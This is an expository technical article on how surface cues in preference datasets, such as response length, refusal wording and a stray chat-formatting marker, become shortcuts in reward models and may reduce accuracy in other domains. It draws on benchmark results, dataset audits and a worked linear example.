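# How shortcuts learned from one part of a preference dataset affect a reward model's accuracy elsewhere

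## Preference data, reward models and shortcuts

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use reward models mainly to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can also use the scores to pick the best of several candidate answers, a method called best-of-N sampling, or to filter training data. They usually build a reward model by copying an existing language model, replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and training the result on human or machine judgements about which of two responses is better (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *RewardBench*).

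A typical preference dataset mixes chat, code, mathematics and safety, and in each part different superficial features happen to accompany the better answer, such as length in one and refusal phrases in another. A reward model can learn to favour such a feature from one part of the data and then favour it everywhere. There is only partial evidence so far on whether this lowers its accuracy on the other parts, and whether the parts that carry the least information about quality do the most damage.

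### From preference pairs to scores

The unit of training data is the preference pair: a prompt with two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Nobody supplies an absolute score, so training has to recover a scale from comparisons alone. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from paired contests. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the chosen response wins:

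$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $x$ the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The margin $m$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, and training lowers its average over all pairs.

Skywork, an AI group at the company Kunlun, gives an example with its published reward models. In a math problem, Jane has 12 apples, gives away 4, buys 1, and splits the rest equally among herself and two siblings. One response correctly divides by three, and the other divides by two, leaving Jane out. The 8-billion-parameter model scores them 13.69 and −9.19, a margin of 22.88 and a loss of about one ten-billionth. The 27-billion-parameter model scores them 0.56 and −8.5, a margin of 9.06 and a loss of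 about 0.0001. The larger model gives the right answer a much lower score than the smaller model does, but this is not a defect, because the loss depends only on the margin. Adding 100 to both of the larger model's scores would leave its loss unchanged. The loss would be 0.69 at a margin of zero and 1.31 at a margin of −1.

The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses' scores, so any features they share cancel out, as does any part of the score that depends only on the prompt. If a feature appears more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, scoring it higher lowers the average loss, whether or not the feature has anything to do with quality.

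How much a shortcut lowers the loss depends on how often it picks out the chosen response. A model that gives every pair a margin of zero has an average loss of 0.69, and it can lower this by adding a fixed bonus to the longer response. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, quote a range of 56% to 63% for how often the longer response is the chosen one in open preference datasets. At 60%, the best bonus is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, which lowers the loss only to 0.67. If instead a feature marks the chosen response in 95% of pairs, the best bonus is 2.94 and the loss falls to 0.20, so most of the loss is gone before the model has learned anything about the answers.

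Other loss functions have not displaced Bradley–Terry. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried seven alternatives on the same data, and none beat it on average. A cross-entropy loss that uses each response's score separately, instead of the margin between the two scores, did much worse than the others.

### A real mixture: Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2

The dataset that Liu, Zeng and colleagues built is a convenient running example because it is public, small and labelled by source. They began with about 378,000 public pairs, 93% of them from a family of synthetic datasets called Magpie, and cut these to 81,973. After the maintainers of RewardBench, a widely used test set, pointed out an overlap with their test prompts, the group removed 4,957 more pairs. The resulting version 0.2 has 77,012 pairs. Wang and colleagues then found 2,504 pairs in which truncation had cut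 the text off before the end of the prompt, which left both sides of the pair identical. The counts below are for the remaining 74,508 pairs.

| Source | Pairs | Content | Who wrote the responses | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 28,285 | Synthetic prompts, many in maths and code | Llama 3.1 70B | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Ultra | 22,624 | Same | Llama 3.1 405B | ArmoRM |
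| OffsetBias | 8,304 | Pairs built to counter length bias and similar errors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,690 | Safety: harmful and benign prompts in adversarial wording | Eight language models | Humans |
| HelpSteer2 | 6,533 | General user requests | Humans and six language models | Humans |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | 2,030 | Synthetic prompts | Llama 3 70B | ArmoRM |
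| Magpie Air | 42 | Synthetic prompts | Llama 3 8B | ArmoRM |

About 71% of the labels come from ArmoRM, which is itself a reward model, so they carry whatever biases it has. Liu, Zeng and colleagues noticed one such bias in ArmoRM, which often rated responses from the 8-billion-parameter Llama above those from the 70-billion-parameter ones. They subtracted small amounts from the ratings by hand to restore the order they expected. In Magpie Ultra, some rejected responses contain a stray formatting token.

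A pair's source does not always identify its domain. The Magpie part, for example, spans many tasks. The published breakdown covers the 59,539 Magpie pairs in the first version, of which 49.8% are mathematics, 13.8% coding and debugging, 13.2% information seeking, 7.6% advice, 6.5% reasoning and 3.7% planning. The rest are brainstorming, creative writing, data analysis, editing and role play. The group deliberately favoured maths and code, keeping the top 30% of those pairs by ArmoRM score and only the top 10% of everything else.

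In the safety pairs from WildGuardMix, the chosen response is a refusal when the prompt is harmful and a compliant answer when it is benign. To protect accuracy outside safety, the group kept only adversarial pairs that an earlier version of its reward model already ranked correctly.

### Cues, shortcuts and low information

A surface cue is a feature, such as length, formatting, refusal wording or a stray token, that can predict the label even though the label isn't meant to record it. A shortcut is a surface cue that a trained model relies on. Researchers can count surface cues in a dataset without training a model, but they have to test a trained model to find out which cues are shortcuts.

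*UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for discovering such cues automatically. Applied to the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a later test set, the method found that apologetic refusals predicted the label with a precision of 1.00 and an odds ratio of 161. (The odds ratio compares the odds of a given label when the phrase is present with the odds when it is absent.) The analysis did not involve a reward model, so it shows that the cue is very strong but not whether any model uses it as a shortcut. Refusing a harmful prompt is correct, so the cue becomes a shortcut only when a model rewards the phrase regardless of the prompt.

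Detecting a shortcut requires cue-opposed pairs, in which the surface cue favours the worse response. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three one-sentence accounts of Schrödinger's cat. A public reward model scored the correct one, which mentions quantum superposition, at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with the wrong word, "entanglement", lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, so the extra length raised the score far more than the error lowered it.

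"Low-information subset" is a looser term with no settled definition. People use it, or similar terms, in at least three senses.

In some subsets of a preference dataset, surface cues predict the labels. A reward model may learn little about quality from such a subset, even if every label is correct and the paired responses differ greatly in quality, because it can reduce its loss using the cues alone. Safety data labeled by a fixed refusal rule is a likely example.

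Another is that the two responses hardly differ in quality. This is hard to measure directly, so *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) measures how similar the responses are as texts. It calls a pair "high information" when the cosine similarity between the responses' embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) is below 0.8. Training on such pairs instead of a random sample of equal size often helped a model of 350 million parameters but made little difference to models of a billion or more. Textual similarity is a rough proxy, though, because nearly identical texts can differ in a way that matters, as the two short sentences about the cat do.

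The last sense is noise, meaning that some labels are wrong. Shen and colleagues swapped chosen and rejected at random in 30% of pairs, across four datasets and four base models, and the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. They conclude that preference datasets are very robust to noise. The lower figure may overstate this robustness, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. For example, a model that dropped from 70% to 55% would keep 79% of its accuracy but lose three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Random flips also pulled the predicted probabilities towards one half, so this kind of noise weakens everything the model learns from the data, good or bad.

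A reward model wrongly learns to rely heavily on the dominant cue when a subset has one, but learns only weakly from a randomly mislabelled subset. The claim that "low-information data does the most harm" could therefore be true of data with a dominant cue and false of randomly mislabelled data.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from three public test sets. In each, a reward model counts as correct when it scores the better response higher.

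RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, so random guessing scores 50%. Its core has four sections: Chat (358 prompts), Chat Hard (456, including trick questions where the worse answer looks good), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431, covering maths and code). Many of the ordinary chat pairs compare responses from a strong and a weak language model, such as GPT-4 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter model. Liu, Yao and colleagues argue that a reward model can pass such a test by recognising the stronger model's style. By October 2024 the best reward models averaged about 94%, which made them hard to tell apart.

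*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (whether an answer stays on the question) and ties. In the first five, the model must pick the one right response out of four, so chance is 25%. Each Ties prompt, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, has several equally good answers. A model scores well on Ties by placing every correct answer above every incorrect one without rating some correct answers much higher than others. The overall score is a plain average over the six domains, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

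RM-Bench is the one built to expose shortcuts. It has 1,327 prompts: 129 in chat, 228 in code, 529 in maths and 441 in safety. For each prompt Liu, Yao and colleagues prepared a correct and an incorrect response, then had a language model rewrite both, so that each exists in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type). Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three splits:

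- **Easy:** the correct response has the longer or more formatted style.
- **Normal:** both responses have the same style.
- **Hard:** the incorrect response has the longer or more formatted style.

Hard therefore consists of cue-opposed pairs for length and formatting. A model that always picked the richer style would score 100% on Easy and zero on Hard, so a Hard score below 50% is evidence that a model favours richer style. In 2024 the top model overall, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, scored 89.0% on Easy and 46.6% on Hard, with Hard scores of 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. The best models have since closed most of the gap, and Wang and colleagues reproduce a Hard score of 93.5% for a later Skywork model trained on a much larger curated dataset. The problem is still clear in the running example, where a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that they trained on the unmodified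 v0.2 data scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard.

### What would show that a shortcut has spread

A low Hard score shows that a model relies on length or formatting, but not which training pairs taught it to. Retraining with and without a suspect subset can test this. To test the safety pairs, for example, one model is trained on the full mixture and another on a mixture of the same size that replaces the safety pairs with more pairs from the other subsets. If a shortcut learned from the safety pairs reduces accuracy in other domains, the first model would be less accurate in chat, code or maths, mainly on pairs where the shortcut favours the wrong response. On RM-Bench, a length shortcut would lower the Hard score and leave the Easy score unchanged or higher. If the Easy, Normal and Hard scores all fell together, another explanation would be more likely.

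Cue-opposed pairs need to oppose the cue that the shortcut relies on. RM-Bench's Hard split opposes only length and Markdown, so a shortcut based on refusal wording could spread into chat with little effect on Hard accuracy. Comparisons also need repeated training runs. Across five runs that differed only in random seed, Wang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.2 points on Hard overall and 2.0 points in its maths part, so a difference of a point or two between single runs is weak evidence of a real effect.

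Even in a clean comparison, differences in reward model accuracy can have causes other than shortcuts. Data size is the easiest to control, and more data can raise or lower accuracy. Shen and colleagues found that more pairs sometimes lowered accuracy on RewardBench, and that 10,000 pairs from one safety dataset beat 140,000 from a general one. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared reward models trained on four datasets, each cut to 60,000 pairs, and average accuracy on RM-Bench still ranged from 52.2% to 60.1%. Those datasets differ in subject matter, in who wrote the responses and in label quality, so the spread cannot be attributed to shortcuts.

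Domain coverage is harder to deal with, because the top-up changes it. If chat pairs replace safety pairs, the model trains on more chat data, so its chat accuracy may rise even if the safety pairs taught it nothing harmful. Malik and colleagues saw how much coverage matters when they trained on two mixtures. The Skywork data helped most with focus and safety, the other mixture helped most with factuality, and the two together beat either alone. A stricter design would keep the subject matter the same by keeping the suspect pairs and removing only the cue, for example by balancing it across chosen and rejected responses.

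Label noise can also be mistaken for a shortcut. Removing a badly labelled subset can raise accuracy everywhere because the remaining labels are better. Cue-opposed pairs help to separate the two explanations, because cleaner labels should improve accuracy on Easy, Normal and Hard, whereas removing the source of a shortcut should help mainly on Hard.

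## The shortcuts found in chat, code, maths and safety data

Researchers need to know which cue a shortcut relies on before they can test whether it has spread. They have found strong candidate cues in safety, maths and code data and weaker ones in chat data. Some cues are associated with the chosen response in one subset and the rejected response in another. For example, the longer response is more often chosen in open chat datasets, but long responses are usually rejected in one part of RewardBench 2.

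### An automated audit of RewardBench 2

Researchers usually look for cues they already suspect, such as length. In *UNMASK*, Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava use a language model to suggest cues instead. GPT-4o reads examples in batches of 40, with the labels hidden, and proposes up to five recurring patterns per batch that the task does not require. It writes each pattern as one line of Python that returns true or false for any example, for instance by checking whether a response has more than 300 words. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the pattern's description, and GPT-4o rewrites any code that fails. The procedure then merges near-duplicate patterns.

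Ravuru and Srivastava then run every test on every example and, in 70% of the data, check whether each test's result is associated with the label. They keep a cue only if the association is significant after correcting for the number of tests, has an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and appears again in the other 30%. They also drop cues that nearly every response with the label shares, and cues that seldom predict it. The method can find only cues that a line of code can express, so it misses tone and writing style.

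The procedure, run separately on each of the six subsets of RewardBench 2, found 195 significant cues in Ties, 163 in Focus, 61 in Safety, four in Math, three in Factuality and none in Precise IF, the subset for precise instruction following. The larger counts include many variants of the same cue, such as "more than 300 words" and "more than 350 words". The table shows some of the strongest or most typical cues.

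| Subset | Cue in the response | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Responses with that label, cue present | Responses with that label, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% | 24% |
| Safety | Numerals | Rejected | 2.4 | 82% | 66% |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 | 82% | 42% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 | 81% | 41% |
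| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% | 21% |
| Math | "Step by step" | Chosen | 3.8 | 50% | 21% |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.8 | 47% | 24% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 | 84% | 72% |

The last column follows from the two before it, and it matters because most prompts have three rejected responses for every chosen one. The 82% for numerals in Safety is therefore only a little above the baseline of about 75%. Markdown headers in Factuality double a response's chance of being chosen, even though their figure is only 47%.

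In Focus, nine of the ten top cues concern length or formatting, and all nine mark rejected responses. Ravuru and Srivastava present this as a measurement of the format bias that earlier work found in reward models, and they connect the length cue in Ties to the known correlation between length and reward. But those known biases favour long or formatted responses, which in Focus are mostly wrong, probably because answers that stray from the question also tend to be long. A reward model with the usual bias would therefore lose points on Focus, so many Focus prompts are cue-opposed for length. In Factuality, Markdown headers accompany the right answer, so a fixed bonus for formatting would help there and hurt in Focus.

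The cue in Math is a didactic opening, "let me help you solve this step by step". Ravuru and Srivastava write that Math rewards this opening over correctness, but their evidence does not establish this, because the chosen responses in Math are the correct ones and the opening therefore accompanies correctness. The opening may be typical of one language model that got more of these problems right. If so, a reward model that recognised that model's responses could exploit the same pattern without needing the phrase.

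For Precise IF, none of the 95 candidate cues survived. Ravuru and Srivastava say they cannot tell whether the subset has no surface cues or has some that their tests cannot express. Each prompt in the subset sets its own constraint, so there may well be no single test that works across all of them.

The audit examined benchmark data and tested no reward models, so the cues it found are not evidence of what reward models have learned. However, these cues can inflate benchmark scores. A reward model that favoured apologies for their own sake would gain points on Safety, and its score would not reveal the fault.

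Ravuru and Srivastava's other experiments show that a strong cue does not always become a shortcut. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They edited each cue out of the text without changing the right answer, then measured how far the prediction moved. The cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, had no reliable effect on either model, although that test had only 27 edited examples. Three other cues affected BERT but not RoBERTa. In film reviews, words such as "excellent" and "awful" predicted the sentiment label well, but removing them barely changed BERT's predictions for any of the 13 cues they could test. These words express the sentiment that the label records, and BERT could presumably still infer it from the rest of the review.

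### Safety: refusal wording

Refusal wording raises the same difficulty, because refusing is often the right answer. In their main text, Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the audit's odds ratio of 161 to apologetic refusals, but in their full list of cues it belongs to a narrower test, which requires that the prompt involve personal information and the response contain a refusal phrase. Apologetic words alone have an odds ratio of 25.5, and opening with an apology or refusal has one of 15.6. The 161 is also inexact. The cue's precision is given as 1.00, meaning that every response with the cue was a chosen one. That would make the raw odds ratio infinite, so the finite figure must reflect rounding or a correction for an empty cell.

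The cues for rejected responses are much weaker. Numerals have an odds ratio of 2.4 and eight or more line breaks have one of 2.0, probably because responses that comply with harmful requests are often numbered instructions.

A labelling rule can directly make refusal a cue in training data. In the WildGuardMix pairs of the Skywork dataset, for example, a refusal is preferred if the prompt asks how to make a bomb and rejected if it asks how to make a cake. A reward model that recognises harmful prompts and refusals can therefore get every label right without learning whether an answer is accurate, clear or complete.

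How much a reward model gains in training from favouring refusals depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose it gives every refusal a fixed bonus, and the chosen response is the refusal for harmful prompts and the other response for benign ones. If 80% of the pairs have harmful prompts, the bonus picks the chosen response 80% of the time, and a bonus of $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ minimises the average loss. If half the prompts are harmful and half are benign, the bonus is right only half the time and does not lower the average loss. The benign pairs are the cue-opposed ones, and a safety subset without them would reward refusal wording in every pair.

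WildGuardMix contains benign prompts, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues may have weakened their effect by keeping only pairs that an earlier reward model ranked correctly. If that model favoured refusals, the pairs it got wrong would include many where it preferred to refuse a benign prompt, and the filter would have removed them. They did not report how the filter changed the balance, so this possibility still needs checking.

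### Maths and code: a stray marker and planted bugs

The clearest artefact in the Skywork data is a chat-formatting marker in Magpie Ultra, which makes up about 30% of the dataset. Magpie Ultra mostly covers maths and code, but the marker is unrelated to either subject. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) noticed it while preparing data for *RM-R1*, in which they trained reward models to write out their reasoning before choosing between two responses. The rejected responses in Magpie Ultra consistently contain a marker of the kind that chat software uses to open a new turn, and the chosen responses do not. The rejected responses also tend to run over several turns, while the chosen ones usually have just one. Chen and colleagues describe the marker's presence as consistent but give no count of affected pairs.

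The way Magpie works suggests how this happened. Its makers give a language model only the opening of a chat template, and the model writes both a user's question and an answer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues explain that each question has five generated answers, and the ones that ArmoRM scores highest and lowest become the chosen and rejected responses. If the language model failed to stop after an answer, it would write the marker and then an invented next turn. ArmoRM would probably score such an answer low, which would put most of the markers on the rejected side. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but it fits both the marker and the extra turns.

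The labels may well be right, since an answer that turns into a conversation with itself is worse, but for nearly a third of the dataset a single token may predict them almost perfectly. Suppose a reward model subtracts five points from any response with the marker and otherwise scores the two responses equally. Its loss on an affected pair is then 0.007, compared with 0.69 without the penalty, even though the penalty doesn't depend on whether the calculations are correct.

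It is less clear how this would hurt accuracy elsewhere. Ordinary responses seldom contain the marker, so a penalty on the marker alone would usually have no effect. A penalty on extra turns or extra text could matter more, and so could gaps in what the reward model learned about maths, because the marker made the pairs too easy to tell apart.

Chen and colleagues removed all of Magpie Ultra and added 10,000 maths pairs from Math-DPO-10K and 8,000 coding pairs from Code-Preference-Pairs. *RLHF + Code*, by the Hugging Face user mayankagarwal, lists the coding dataset at 54,000 rows. According to Chen and colleagues, the coding dataset's makers have a language model plant bugs in a piece of code. They then manipulate the examples further, for instance by swapping the broken and corrected versions or deleting comments that point out the errors.

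This design removes many of the usual cues. The two programs in a pair differ mainly in the bug, so their length, layout and style largely cancel out in the margin. Many of these pairs would count as low-information by the text-similarity measure of Shen and colleagues, but the label depends on whether the program works, which is what a reward model for code should learn.

Planted bugs can still leave cues of their own:

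- **Leftover comments.** If the makers miss some of the comments that describe a bug, those comments identify the rejected version. If they delete comments only from the broken version, having fewer comments becomes a cue instead.
- **Missing code.** Deleting a line is an easy way to break a program. If many bugs are deletions, the shorter program will usually be the rejected one.
- **A narrow range of bugs.** A language model may plant the same few errors again and again, such as a changed comparison sign. A reward model could learn to spot those and miss the mistakes that real programmers and language models make.
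- **Rewriting.** The language model may tidy or rename things while it adds the bug, so that traces of its style mark the broken version.

These shortcuts are inferences from how the dataset was constructed. Counting comments, lines and types of edit in the chosen and rejected responses would show which ones occur in the data, without training a reward model.

### Chat: length, and a subset built against it

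Chat data has no cue as sharp as the stray marker. Length is the best measured of its stylistic cues. Wang and colleagues quote 2024 figures in which the longer response is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.6 to 2.9. That is similar to the ratio for Markdown headers in Factuality and far below the ratio for apologetic words in Safety. But longer responses are preferred throughout this range, so mixing several chat datasets does not cancel out the preference.

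Part of the preference for length is legitimate, because a longer answer often includes more of what the user asked for, but the labels do not separate the legitimate part from the rest. In HelpSteer2, the main source of ordinary chat in the Skywork data, human annotators rate verbosity as well as helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity. Liu, Zeng and colleagues choose the preferred response by its helpfulness rating alone. If annotators overrate the helpfulness of longer answers, the labels will contain that error.

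Another part of the Skywork data is designed to counter such cues. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) introduced about 8,500 pairs in which strong language models wrote the rejected responses to appear well formed but contain specific errors, so a reward model that judges by appearance would pick the wrong response. The responses are also short, averaging 222 tokens compared with 690 in HelpSteer2.

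Park and colleagues also built EvalBiasBench, a test with six kinds of misleading item. In four of them, the wrong response is longer, contains more concrete detail, draws on familiar knowledge, or continues the given text instead of following the instruction. In the other two, the prompt refers to a missing text or the material contains a second instruction. Two existing reward models, Eurus-RM-7B and RM-Mistral-7B, got 41% and 47% of the length items right, slightly worse than guessing.

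The most informative results concern an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that compares two responses directly.

| Training data | Length | Concreteness | Missing text | Nested instruction | All six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 53.6% | 61.5% | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary preference data | 76.5% | 92.9% | 34.6% | 29.2% | 66.3% |
| With OffsetBias pairs | 85.3% | 100.0% | 92.3% | 50.0% | 85.0% |

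Ordinary preference data greatly improved the model on length (34 items) but made it much worse on prompts with a missing text (26 items), presumably because the model learned to prefer a response that invents the text over one that asks for it. The OffsetBias pairs reversed this decline, raising accuracy on missing text from 35% to 92%. That change is too large to put down to chance, even in so small a category. However, the same team designed both the pairs and the test, so a good result was expected and does not show that the pairs help with other kinds of cue.

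If the longer or more polished response is nearly always the wrong one, pairs like these can overcorrect and teach a reward model another shortcut, which is to penalise length and polish. Whether that happens in a mixture depends on how many pairs favour each direction. OffsetBias makes up about 11% of the Skywork data, so its pairs are more likely to offset a preference for length from other subsets than to reverse it.

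### How early in a response the label shows

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a response a reward model needs to predict the label, which counting cues one at a time does not show. They cut every response in version 0.2 of the Skywork data to its first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of tokens and trained a reward model on each version, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma as the base model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench.

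| RewardBench section | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80.7% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 59.8% |
| Chat Hard | 70.4% | 71.1% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| Safety | 82.2% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 80.3% |
| Reasoning | 70.4% | 77.7% | 81.0% | 74.5% |
| Reported total | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |

The reward model trained on the first 40% of each response beat the one trained on full responses by only half a point, well within the variation one would expect between training runs. Which model scores higher depends on how one combines the four sections. A plain average gives 75.9% for full responses and 75.2% for the first 40%. If each prompt counts equally, the figures are 74.6% and 77.6%, because Reasoning has nearly half the prompts. The total also doesn't show that the model trained on the first 40% scored more than ten points higher in Reasoning and about ten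 points lower in Chat.

Qi and colleagues conclude that the signal that separates chosen from rejected responses lies mostly in the early tokens. Their tests on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, also support this. When they trained on one quality at a time, such as honesty or truthfulness, accuracy averaged about 88% with full responses and was still about 70% with only the first tenth. They found a similar pattern in a dataset of human-written responses, so it is not just a result of how language models write.

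An early signal in a response could be either a surface cue or a sign of real quality. Qi and colleagues give the example of a question about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, where the first sentence of each response already states the right or wrong answer. A reward model that scores the responses on that sentence is not taking a shortcut. Refusals also tend to come in the first sentence, which may be why Safety accuracy barely changed even when three quarters of each response was removed. That result could occur whether the model has learned when to refuse or has only learned to favour refusals.

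Truncation does not remove every surface cue. Qi and colleagues cut both responses by the same proportion, so the longer one stays longer and length remains a cue. Cues near the end are more likely to disappear. In Magpie Ultra, the stray marker probably comes after the first answer has finished, so truncation would remove it from many rejected responses, and the reward model would probably learn more from the maths. That could explain part of the gain in Reasoning. It cannot explain all such gains, since keeping only the first half of the responses in a different mixture, from the RLHFlow project, raised Reasoning accuracy from 59.8% to 83.7%. The same cut slightly lowered Reasoning accuracy with UltraFeedback.

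The experiment also does not show that the later text lacks useful information. The drop in Chat suggests that it contains some, at least for ordinary conversation, and the small base model may have been unable to use the information that was there. Liu, Zeng and colleagues reached 93.1% on RewardBench with the same dataset and an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with the 75.9% that Qi and colleagues got from full responses. Training on only the last 60% of each response would test more directly how much the later text adds. Repeating that test with a larger model would show whether the result comes from the data or the model's size.

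## How a cue learned on one subset reaches another

All the subsets of a preference dataset train the same reward model, which uses the same internal features to score a maths solution, a refusal and a piece of advice. If a cue such as length lowers the loss on maths pairs, training gives it more weight, and the model applies that weight to chat pairs too unless it can limit the cue to maths. How far a cue spreads depends on how well the model can limit it to the domain where it was learned, and on how many pairs in other domains the cue predicts wrongly.

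### One set of weights for every domain

A reward model turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation $h$, and its final layer computes a weighted sum of them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training step on one pair changes the score of any other response. For simplicity they assume that training changes only the final layer. Subtracting the change for a rejected response from the change for a chosen one gives the change in another pair's margin:

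$$\Delta m' = \eta\,(1-\sigma(m))\,\langle h'_c - h'_r,\; h_c - h_r\rangle$$

Here $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the representations of the chosen and rejected responses in the training pair, and $h'_c$ and $h'_r$ are those in the other pair. The learning rate is $\eta$, and $1-\sigma(m)$ is the probability the model gives to the wrong ranking of the training pair. The last term, an inner product, is positive when the chosen response differs from the rejected one in similar ways in both pairs, and negative when it differs in opposite ways.

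The formula doesn't depend on which subset a pair comes from. Suppose the chosen response in a maths pair is the longer one. If the representation encodes length the same way in every subset, training on that pair raises the margin of chat pairs whose chosen response is longer and lowers it for those whose chosen response is shorter. In practice, training usually changes the whole network, which adds terms to the formula. Razin and colleagues trained all the weights in their experiments, and the results still matched their predictions.

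In one of those experiments, the training prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses were four handwritten expressions of agreement, and the rejected responses were four handwritten expressions of disagreement. The reward models then ranked paraphrases of these responses perfectly. A preference for refusals or apologies could presumably also carry over to new wordings.

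A reward model can usually detect a maths problem from the prompt, but this alone does not confine a cue to maths. Anything that depends only on the prompt adds equally to both responses' scores, so it cancels out in the margin between them. To confine the cue, the model needs a feature that depends on both the prompt and the response, such as "long answer to a maths problem".

### A worked example

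The following example is invented, with numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Each pair has a quality gap $q$, which is how much better the chosen response is, and a cue gap $s$, which is how much more of the cue it has. The cue could be length. The reward model's margin is

$$m = a\,q + b\,s$$

and training sets the weights $a$ and $b$. In the maths pairs, the longer response is always the chosen one, and the model's features show no difference in quality. In the chat pairs, the chosen response is always clearly better, and it is the longer one half the time.

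| Training pairs | Quality gap | Cue gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0 | +1 | $b$ |
| Chat, longer response chosen | 1 | +1 | $a+b$ |
| Chat, shorter response chosen | 1 | −1 | $a-b$ |

Many choices of weights rank all these pairs correctly. Suppose training finds the smallest weights (the lowest $a^2+b^2$) that give every pair a margin of at least 1. The maths pairs require $b \geq 1$, and the chat pairs with a shorter chosen response require $a - b \geq 1$, so the solution is $a=2$ and $b=1$. Without the maths pairs, the solution would be $a=1$ and $b=0$, and the cue would have no weight.

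Each model ranks all its own training pairs correctly, but the two differ on a new chat pair whose better response is only slightly better and is shorter (a quality gap of 0.4 and a cue gap of −1). The model trained only on chat gives this pair a margin of +0.4 and ranks it correctly. The model trained on the mixture gives it a margin of $2 \times 0.4 - 1 = -0.2$, so it ranks the worse response higher.

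The mixed model makes this mistake on every cue-opposed pair with a quality gap below $b/a$, which is one half. It makes no mistakes when the two responses are equally long or the better one is longer.

The effect shrinks as the quality gap in the maths pairs grows. If that gap is $k$ instead of zero, the same calculation gives $b/a = (1-k)/2$. At $k=0.2$, ranking every maths pair by quality alone would require $a=5$, while using the cue as well requires only $a=1.67$ and $b=0.67$. The cue therefore still gets weight, and the model misjudges cue-opposed pairs with a quality gap below 0.4. At $k=1$, the maths pairs are as informative about quality as the chat pairs, and the cue gets no weight.

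In this example, the subset with the least information about quality does the most harm, but only because the cue always predicts preference in the same direction.

### Why training tends towards the smallest weights

Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to lower the loss, favors small weights even though the Bradley–Terry loss has no term that penalizes large ones. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for linear models trained with losses of this kind, on data that some set of weights can rank perfectly.

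Once a model ranks every pair correctly, making all the weights larger always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit, but their ratio settles down. The loss on a pair with a large margin $m$ is roughly $e^{-m}$, so the pairs with the smallest margins soon account for nearly all of the loss. In the example, weights of 10 and 5 give the maths pairs and the cue-opposed chat pairs a margin of 5, and the other chat pairs a margin of 15. Each pair with a margin of 5 contributes about 22,000 times as much loss as a pair with a margin of 15. Further training therefore raises the smallest margins, and the ratio of the weights approaches that of the smallest weights that give every pair a margin of at least 1. Statisticians call those weights the maximum-margin solution.

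Razin and colleagues apply this result to a reward model in which only the final layer changes. *Position* (2026), an essay on research methods in machine learning, notes that Lyu and Li in 2020 extended the result to a class of deep networks and observed the same tendency in small image classifiers.

A shortcut can also gain weight when it isn't needed to predict the labels. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) presents a proof that, in one setting, linear classifiers depend more on the shortcut than on a reliable feature that predicts every label perfectly. This happens because they tend towards the maximum-margin solution. The maths pairs with a quality gap of 0.2 are similar, because the cue allows smaller weights there.

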